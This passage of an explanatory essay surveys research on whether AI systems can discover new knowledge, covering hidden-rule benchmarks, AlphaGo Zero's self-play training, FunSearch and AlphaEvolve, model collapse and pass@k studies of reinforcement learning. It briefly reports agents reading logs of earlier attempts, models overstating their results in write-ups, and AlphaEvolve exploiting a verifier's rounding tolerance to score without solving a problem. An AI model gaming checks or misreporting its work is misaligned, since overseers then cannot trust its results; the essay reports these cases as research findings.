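The scoring was generous, because a model lost nothing by submitting wrong rules along with the right ones. Language models did the scoring, although people checked many of the results. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another. Even so, finding five unfamiliar rules by experiment counts against the strong claim that a language model can only reproduce rules it has read. It is less clear that these rules required new concepts, because a hidden rule might combine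 familiar quantities in an unfamiliar way. This is hard to check, since ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in future training data.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used simpler worlds and made the details public. A model had to infer the rules of a world from 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, and it couldn't run experiments. It then had to restate the rules precisely, use them to make predictions and review its own work. Each of these later steps took place in a new session, and only the model's written answers carried over.

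In one world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration ($F=mv$), so an object moves at full speed as soon as somebody pushes it and stops when the push ends. Another world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because of what it is made of. In the third, "Decay World", every quantity that can be measured directly shrinks by 1% per second. Each model had five attempts at each world, with these numbers of passes:

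| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F=mv$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the $F=mv$ world, GPT-5.5 inferred acceptable rules and made correct predictions in all five attempts, even though this law of motion contradicts nearly every physics textbook it was trained on. The law does have something in common with Aristotle's physics. GPT-5.5 still failed three of the attempts because its lists of rules were redundant or badly organized. If only the content had counted, the three models would have passed nine of the 15 attempts instead of six. Gemini usually reverted to the familiar law $F=ma$, even though the observations contradicted it.

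Decay World was harder because the models had to recognize that a spring, a cooling cup, a spinning top and an orbiting marble all followed one rule. For example, a spring that first swings by 10 cm swings by 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, since $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37. The models made 60 numerical predictions about new situations and got the direction right in all of them, but the amount right in only 37. A single wrong prediction failed an entire attempt, so the models passed none of their attempts.

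The wrong amounts usually came from applying ordinary physics. Most often, the models treated energy as the quantity that decayed and calculated everything else from it. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1% per second, the swing would fall by only about 0.5%. Zhang interprets this as a gap between the models' qualitative and quantitative reasoning. The design of the test may also have contributed, because ordinary mechanics otherwise holds in Decay World, and a solver with only ten observations might reasonably be unsure which quantities share the 1% rate.

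Some of the other criteria were also strict. A model could fail for mentioning a standard physics concept, even to say that it didn't apply. It could also fail for predicting how a feather falls in a vacuum instead of objecting, as Aristotle would have, that a vacuum is impossible. The models were more clearly weak at reviewing their own work. In every world, they reported finding no errors in at least two thirds of the attempts that contained one.

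### Research the models had not seen

A more realistic test uses a real problem that humans have solved too recently for the solution to be in a model's training data. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, much as the models in Zhang's worlds overlooked their own errors.

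Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew about the method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so the older models' low scores can't be due entirely to a failure to invent the method. Some of the difficulty must lie in carrying out the work, such as choosing settings and getting a method to run well. A test like this also stops measuring invention once the answer enters the training data, as it had for the newer models.

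Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Their review is a more demanding test than a numerical score, because a researcher can reject a paper for choosing the wrong experiment or drawing a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. But the study covered only two questions, and the researchers had already answered them in their own way, which could make them less receptive to a different approach.

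Failures like these are good evidence about a particular model with particular tools and a particular budget, but much weaker evidence about language models in general, because the next model may succeed. Scores on ARIA's test rose considerably in about six months, and the vintage models got better at Python with more training. Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of abduction would gain support if models kept failing as they grew, even with clean data and enough time to experiment. AI proofs of open mathematical problems don't refute the claim on their own, because a proof can start from axioms that people have already chosen. The counterexample would be much stronger if a capable model trained on text from before 1907, with no later text leaking in, proposed the equivalence principle without a hint.

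## Learning by trial and selection instead of from examples

In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a speech recorded in June 2026 for a meeting on AI in science and mathematics, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton explains why he thinks imitation can't be both good and novel. He begins with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a researcher's work novel and good, then adds that no part of it is both. Sutton thinks this describes most of generative AI. A generative model's output is good where it follows the training data, because the people who produced the data did good work. The model also makes some of its choices at random, so it can depart from the data and produce something new, but nothing makes that new output good.

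Sutton doesn't mind this in a system that summarizes documents, since a summary shouldn't contain new facts. But science needs discovery, which he thinks takes three steps: variation, evaluation and selective retention. You try many things, see which ones work and keep those. Natural selection and reinforcement learning both work this way. The variation has to be partly informed, because a good scientist doesn't pick theories at random, but if it were fully informed there would be nothing left to discover.

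A model that has only learned from examples produces variation, but Sutton says it can't evaluate the results, so a good new idea gets lost among the bad ones. A person can evaluate them instead, for example by asking for ten pictures and keeping the best. Sutton is more interested in cases where the system has a clear objective of its own, such as checkmate or a valid proof.

He therefore counts several well-known systems as examples of discovery, including AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs that a proof checker will accept, and Claude Code, a language model that writes programs and runs them to see if they work. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* stresses that he is criticizing only "ordinary" generative AI, and notes that nobody knows how far the evaluation loop can be extended beyond games, programming and other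 tasks that are easy to test.

### Objections to the speech

The claim that an output is never both good and novel is false if taken literally. A model samples from probabilities it learned from data, so a single answer can depend on both chance and the data. For example, most of GPT-4's successful combinations of six language skills must have been new. Sutton's point about evaluation still holds, because GPT-4 failed to combine six skills far more often than it succeeded, and only grading could identify the successes.

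Critics also objected that the speech describes an older kind of language model. Developers now train their models with reinforcement learning against verifiers, which involves all three of Sutton's steps. He partly concedes this when he says that some language models have been extended beyond supervised learning and that his limit applies only to the extent that they still rely on it. That makes his claim easier to defend, but it then covers few of the systems people use today.

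Another objection is that Sutton gives the game-playing programs too much credit. People gave AlphaGo the rules of Go and the goal of winning, and a language model can also make discoveries if people give it an equally strict test. Sutton would probably agree, since he ends by urging people to share their goals with AI scientists. The disagreement is then mostly about whether the credit belongs to the model or to the loop of trial and selection around it.

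### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's Go programs are the cleanest comparison between learning from examples and learning by trial. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In the original AlphaGo, one network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself, while another learned to predict who would win. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

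Lee said move 37 of the second game convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. But *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* from If Anyone Builds It points out that a skeptic could still reply that AlphaGo had only applied human skills more consistently than humans do. This suspicion was reasonable, since the chess models trained on weak players later showed that consistency alone can be worth hundreds of rating points.

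DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Training begins with a neural network whose parameters are random. Given a position $s$, the network outputs a probability $p$ for every move and a number $v$, its estimate of the result, where $-1$ is a loss and $+1$ is a win.

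To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+U(s,a),\qquad U(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions that the move has led to, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The $U$ term steers the search toward moves with high $P$ and low $N$. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

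The program then plays a move with probability

$$\pi_a\propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature, as in the sampling of text. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, $z$. Finally, the network trains on the recorded positions to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The updated network then guides the search in the next games.

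For example, suppose the network gives move A a probability of 90% and move B 10%. The search finds that A soon loses a group of stones, so it spends 400 simulations on A and 1,200 on B. At a temperature of 1, the search probabilities are 25% for A and 75% for B. Training moves the network's probabilities toward these, so the next search starts out favoring B and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

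The second term has the same form as a language model's pretraining loss, so AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation. But it imitates its own search, which plays much better than the network alone. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe this as learning from the strongest player in the world, AlphaGo itself.

### How strong the programs became

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had trained for several months and beaten Lee. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. DeepMind then rated the programs on a scale where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning.

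| Program | Trained on human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. The two programs used similar algorithms, but Master also used hand-designed input features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of training on human games.

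Silver and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison of human examples and self-play when they trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. At first it played better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The network trained on expert moves remained better at predicting what human professionals would do, even though it was now worse at Go, much as the commenter titotal expected of a GPT trained on human chess. The comparison is not a perfect test, because the two networks also learned from different numbers of games.

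AlphaGo Zero's learning only partly resembled a human's. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a beginner. It later found many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and then came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it took a long time to learn ladders, capturing patterns that can run across the whole board, which human players learn almost at once.

The next program, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each. AlphaGo Zero had used a new version of the network to generate games only after it won 55% of a match against the best earlier version. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo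 after two. Full training took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

Four hours is less impressive given how much computation it involved. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a preliminary version that used 5,000 specialized chips just to generate the games.

In the final matches, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. It beat AlphaGo Zero even though, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, it did not use the symmetries of the Go board, which AlphaGo Zero had exploited. Against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six. The other 839 were draws, so by the usual rating formula AlphaZero was only about 50 points ahead. But it examined only about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million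 for Stockfish.

### What the programs still got from people

These results refute the idea that a trained system needs human examples to become better than humans, but they don't show that a system can exceed everything people supply. DeepMind's engineers designed the search and the network, and the rules of the game let the program simulate play exactly and determine the winner every time. It could therefore play millions of games without risk. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Axios in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero's roughly five million games were "vastly more" than Lee had played to become a champion.

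Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Because every game of Go has a winner, even two networks playing at random produce some successes to learn from. By contrast, a program that proposed random proofs of a hard theorem would fail every time and have nothing to select.

AlphaZero thus went beyond the combined knowledge of human players, but not beyond the information in the rules or its objective, which was to win.

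### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If AlphaZero found ideas that human players lacked, people might be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas inside the network. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal values and used optimization to find directions that distinguished some lines of play from others. They kept the concepts that another network could learn and that didn't seem to appear in human games.

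Each concept came with chess positions where it affected the best move. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

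The study had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. It also selected concepts for being teachable, so it doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn. But it is evidence that self-play produced ideas strong players could use, and that AlphaZero's advantage didn't come entirely from calculating more.

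### Language models that propose while a program selects

Trial and selection can work without an opponent, for example on mathematical problems whose candidate solutions can be scored. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which uses a language model to write programs that solve such problems. A person first writes an evaluator, which runs each program and scores its output. The language model is given some of the best programs so far and writes a new one. If the new program scores well, it is added to the pool of programs used in later prompts.

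One problem was to find the largest set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points in the set lie on a line. The grid has $3^8$, or 6,561, points. The largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Anyone can verify this result without trusting the language model, because a computer can check every pair of points in the set in moments.

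FunSearch evolved short functions, while its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) can change much longer programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. In both systems the language model stays the same during the search, and only the pool of programs improves. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) also trains the model, using reinforcement learning while the model works on a single problem, which makes the process more like AlphaZero's.

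Unlike AlphaZero, these systems still depend on human examples. A random change to a program nearly always breaks it, but the language model was trained on a great deal of human code, so a useful share of its changes run and do something sensible. In Sutton's terms, pretraining makes the variation informed, and the evaluator supplies what he thinks generative AI lacks.

Someone also has to decide what the evaluator measures. Christian Perone, in a blog post on automated discovery, argues that today's loops are getting good at exploring and recombining existing ideas, but that it's unclear whether they can change the assumptions behind those ideas or the criteria for what counts as a discovery. For example, a score for the size of a set of points doesn't measure whether a different problem would be more interesting to a mathematician.

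### When checking is easier than producing

FunSearch works because checking a solution takes far less effort than finding one. For the same reason, a model can train on its own output. It makes many attempts, a verifier throws out the failures, and the model trains on the rest. The remaining attempts are better on average than the model's unfiltered output, so they can serve as examples, much as the moves chosen by search do in AlphaGo Zero.

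How well this works depends on the verifier's mistakes. Suppose a share $q$ of the model's attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these but also a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,b}$$

If the model is right 10% of the time and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 92% of the accepted answers are correct. On a harder problem, where the model is right once in a thousand attempts, the same verifier gives a set in which only 9% are correct. A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be useless on the hard ones, where new abilities would matter most. With a perfect verifier, every accepted answer is correct, but the model still has to succeed sometimes. (Researchers dispute whether such training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.)

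The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats the verifier's mistakes as fixed. A system under selection finds those mistakes and exploits them more. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner saw this when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). One geometry problem required certain distances between points to be equal, and the verifier allowed for tiny rounding errors. AlphaEvolve got the maximum score without solving the problem by putting many of the points in almost the same place, so that the verifier accepted the distances as equal. Exact arithmetic can close a loophole like this, but it's much harder to write an exact test for a good scientific explanation.

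### Training on unfiltered output

Without a verifier, a model that trains on its own output tends to get worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it write a new dataset. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. Text quality fell with each generation. By the ninth, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

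This "model collapse" starts with the loss of whatever is rare. If a fact appears in one text out of 1,000, and each model writes 1,000 texts for its successor, the chance that none of them contains the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one can learn the fact. Errors also build up, because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes.

The experiment assumes that developers throw away the original text, which they have no reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in each generation, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained each model on the original text and everything earlier models had written. This prevented the collapse in their experiments.

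They also prove the result for a simple linear model. If each new dataset replaces the last, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the datasets accumulate, the $n$th one is $1/n$ of the total, so it adds only about $1/n^2$ as much squared error as the first. The sum $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\cdots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its original level however long the process continues. Keeping the old data stops the model from getting much worse, but doesn't improve it.

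A model can sometimes improve without a separate verifier if its answers are already reliable enough. The small network that taught itself to add 100-digit numbers improved this way.

In August 2026, Sutton called the industry's turn to synthetic data "a big mistake", according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data ...* He was criticizing the use of text written by another model. AlphaGo Zero's training data were also synthetic, since no person played any of its 29 million games, but each game's recorded result was correct even when the network had predicted it badly.

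## Does reinforcement learning add abilities to a language model?

Reinforcement learning with a verifier makes a language model give correct answers more often. Researchers dispute whether it also teaches the model to solve problems it could not solve before. Some think it only makes the model more likely to choose correct answers it could already write, much as a low sampling temperature did for the chess models that learned from weak players.

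### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test gives a model many attempts at each problem, both before and after the training. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves two test problems with probabilities 0.1 and 0.02, and the trained model solves them with probabilities 0.9 and 0. With one attempt per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 0.06 for the base model and 0.45 for the trained model. The base model moves ahead at 14 attempts, and at 256 it averages about 1.0 while the trained model averages 0.5. The trained model is better for someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

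Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The base models were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every set of problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Even a trained model that started nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

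Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems it solved and, leaving out an ambiguous case, for five of the six AIME problems. These are small samples, but they suggest that guessing doesn't account for all the correct answers. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

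Yue and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions that a stronger model wrote. Distilled models could often solve problems that their base models couldn't solve even with many attempts.

### Why gains can come with losses

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a mathematical account of the crossing. (The theorem is unrelated to Wolpert's.) Liu treats a language model as a mixture of fixed strategies, each of which works on some problems. If the base model uses strategy $j$ with probability $w_{0,j}$, an idealized form of reinforcement learning changes this to

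$$w_{\tau,j}\propto w_{0,j}\,e^{\tau f_j}$$

where $f_j$ is the strategy's average success over all problems and $\tau$ is the amount of training. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so a model that uses one strategy more must use others less.

Suppose strategy A solves 60% of the problems, strategy B solves the other 40%, and the base model uses each half the time. After training, it uses A 90% of the time. Its success rate with one attempt rises from 50% to 58%, but with two attempts it falls from 75% to 67%, because the model now rarely tries B.

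Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of solving at least one problem. If that loss falls on the hardest problems, the curves must cross. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without lowering its chance of solving any of them.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". That conclusion mostly follows from the assumptions that the list of strategies never changes and no strategy improves. The theorem is a good explanation of why training can make some problems harder for a model, but it does not show whether a real network can learn a new strategy.

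### Answers with a probability of zero

A second theorem concerns a model's support, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, consider an update that makes correct answers more likely while keeping the model as close as possible to the base model. If $q(y\mid x)$ is the base model's probability of giving output $y$ to question $x$, the new probability is

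$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}}{1-c+e^{\beta}c}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the total probability of all correct outputs, and $\beta$ is the strength of the update. If $c$ is 0.001 and $e^\beta$ is 1,000, the chance of a correct answer rises to about 50%. If $c$ is zero, it stays at zero however strong the update is. Training of this kind can't reach anything outside the base model's support.

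This rules out very little in practice. A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives exactly zero. Every finite text therefore has a nonzero probability, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. The main exception is sampling that excludes unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both kept only the most likely tokens at each step, enough to make up 95% of the probability, so some texts could never appear.

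The formula also treats each question separately. Under the formula, training could only raise the chance of a correct answer, so pass@k could never fall. Real models stop solving some questions because a single network handles all of them, and a change that helps with one can hurt another. For the same reason, practice on some questions can help with others that the model has never solved, which the theorem doesn't cover.

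The number of attempts sets a much tighter limit. A model can only learn from a success that it actually produces. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts and training allows 16, the chance of seeing a success is about 1 in 60,000. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what happens the rest of the time in GRPO, a widely used algorithm. It gives attempt $i$ the score

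$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation for the group of attempts, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average of zero, so every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to learning. The hardest problems, where a new ability would matter most, are the likeliest to go to waste.

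### A model with longer training

ProRL, a project at the chipmaker Nvidia, is a prominent case for the view that reinforcement learning adds abilities. It gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters an unusually long course of reinforcement learning, with measures to keep the model exploring. Its developers reported that this expanded what the model could solve. Wu and colleagues, who include several of those developers, examined this more closely, counting a question as solved if at least one of a fixed number of attempts was correct.

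The results varied widely by task. The table compares ProRL's first version with the model it started from. That starting model was not strictly a base model, because it had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

| Task | Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring a graph with 20 points | 1 | 0% | 88% |
| | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| A task called boxnet | 1 | 2% | 10% |
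| | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On boxnet, the trained model was still well ahead after 16,384 attempts, which is hard to explain if training only made it give its old answers more often. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to coordinate steps it could already do separately, or to write its answers in the required format. They adjusted the prompts and grading to allow for formatting differences, but those differences might still matter.

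Across 3,404 questions, ProRL's second version solved 48 that the original model never solved and failed to solve 175 that the original had solved. The original had solved three quarters of the questions, so there were more questions to lose than to gain. The trained model gained about 6% of the unsolved questions and lost about 7% of the solved ones. Some of the questions also tested factual knowledge, which a model is unlikely to gain from practice at reasoning.

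Lucky guesses also become a bigger problem when models get a very large number of attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 93% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL's first version solved 83%, a difference of three problems. With that many attempts, random guessing would almost certainly hit the right number. The trained model's answers varied less, so it probably made fewer different guesses.

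More training doesn't reliably help. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, 300 steps of reinforcement learning reduced a model's pass@256 on olympiad problems from 88.0% to 79.7%, and the losses grew as training continued. Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of one base model on the same set of problems, one by imitating written solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning copy did better with one attempt (41% against 36%), but the imitation copy did better with 256 attempts (67% against 55%).

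### Learning to combine known functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment in which a model knew the parts of a task but hadn't practiced combining them. The parts were functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing it. Each function had a meaningless name such as "func_16", so the model couldn't have met it in pretraining. The model first learned what each function did. The researchers then hid the definitions and asked it to apply one function to the output of another.

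Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach one language model to combine them. When the training included combinations of two functions, the model learned to handle new pairs and longer chains than any it had practiced. Training it to imitate its own correct answers didn't have this effect. The skill carried over to a number puzzle for which the model had learned only the basic operations.

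The pass@k results depended on difficulty. According to *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), a blog summary with the same title as the paper, the gap between the two models closed on single functions as the number of attempts grew, and to a lesser extent on pairs. The trained model kept a large lead on chains of three or more. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new abilities because they used tasks the models could already do fairly well.

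Later experiments don't all agree. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it could solve each part separately.

Much of this conflict may come from differences in how often the model already succeeds when reinforcement learning begins. A model that gets each step of a chain right 10% of the time completes a two-step chain once in 100 attempts, which is often enough to learn from, but a five-step chain only once in 100,000. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) observed this with string functions taken from Yuan and colleagues. On five-step chains, the model never found a correct answer, even with twice as many attempts, so it received no reward. After a short period of imitation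 made correct answers common enough to learn from, reinforcement learning improved the model steadily, although only 77% of the answers it had imitated were correct.

Whether reinforcement learning adds an ability also depends on the kind of combination required. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write programs that matched sample inputs and outputs. The models learned from worked examples how to combine operations, but only if no simpler program would have done the same job. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but didn't extend it. This task is harder in one way than the string task, because the model has to work out which functions to apply and in what order, rather than being told in the question. Similarly, on *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, reinforcement learning greatly improved separate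 skills, but accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of solution.

Larger models can also benefit from training on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems into pairs, so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Training on these pairs instead of single problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Because these figures are averages over eight attempts, they can't show whether the models gained a new ability or became more reliable at using one they already had.

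### A few examples from a teacher

If the obstacle is a lack of successes, a few solutions from outside might remove it. Cai and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first gave each model 256 attempts per problem to identify the problems it could solve only with many attempts and those it couldn't solve at all. They then chose ten problems from each group, obtained solutions from a teacher model, and trained the smaller model on those solutions. Next, they trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this process three times, testing the model afresh each time.

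On two years of AIME problems and a broader test, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that training can move the limit that Yue and colleagues measured. It isn't evidence that reinforcement learning can do so alone, because the crucial solutions, though surprisingly few, came from a teacher. Distillation was already known to extend the range of problems a model can solve.

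### What changes inside the model

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied what the improvement consists of using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values into features that people can interpret. In a small Qwen model, the features that grew during training mostly concerned arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. Strengthening these features in the original model, without reinforcement learning, raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. This score required both a correct answer and the right format. Accuracy without the format requirement changed much less, so most of the early gain came from presenting answers in a way the grader could read.

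They then continued training for 2,000 steps, and accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a modest but real improvement in reasoning. This improvement came more slowly than the formatting changes, which were mostly complete after 50 steps, so a study that stops early could miss it.

Du and colleagues also examined 29 grade-school problems that another small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, but the problems weren't far beyond the original model's abilities, since it solved them in 23.5% of single attempts. The problems had counted as failures only because the model got them wrong when it always chose its most likely next token.

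Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on harder problems, 120 from the AIME. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

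The trained model consistently began its answers with "Alright", and making the base model start with that one word recovered 35% of the gain. The word has no mathematical content, but it may lead the base model to imitate more careful solutions from its pretraining data.

The later choices contributed more, and simple rules such as inserting "Wait" couldn't replace them. So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution but was worse at deciding what direction it should take. This deficit is considerable, because four percent of a typical solution here is about 250 tokens, and knowing which step to take next is a large part of mathematical skill.

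### When a rare answer counts as an ability

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differed in how close the models already were to solving the problems. When a model already solves a problem fairly often, reinforcement learning mainly makes it more reliable, and the original model can match it given a practical number of attempts. When a model knows the steps but seldom completes the whole chain, training can make it much more capable than the original, provided it can start with chains that sometimes succeed. When a model never succeeds, it needs easier problems or outside examples. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is less clear how often each case arises in the most capable systems.

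Whether training appears to add an ability can also depend on $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem. In the graph-coloring task, the original model solved 29% of the problems within 256 attempts and the trained model solved all of them, which looks like a new ability. But the same original model solved 90% within 4,096 attempts, which suggests the ability was there before training.

If we counted any answer the original model might ever produce as within its ability, we would have to credit it with every ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even a program that typed random tokens would find the right reasoning. AlphaGo Zero's network also gave some probability to winning moves when its parameters were still random, but nobody would conclude that it could already play Go.

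A long proof shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will then get the whole proof right about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 97%, it will get the whole proof right 54% of the time, even though it could already do each step before training.

The original model had an ability if people could have used it. They could have if the model succeeded once in ten attempts and a verifier picked out the correct answer. If it succeeded once in several million attempts, finding that answer would take more computation than most problems justify, and without a verifier nobody would recognize it among the failures. It seems more accurate to credit reinforcement learning with an ability that was this rare, even though pretraining supplied the parts.

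Even if reinforcement learning only made a model produce answers it could already give more often, this wouldn't limit the model to human ability. A base model's rare outputs can include correct solutions that no person has written down, and a verifier rewards these the same way it rewards familiar ones.

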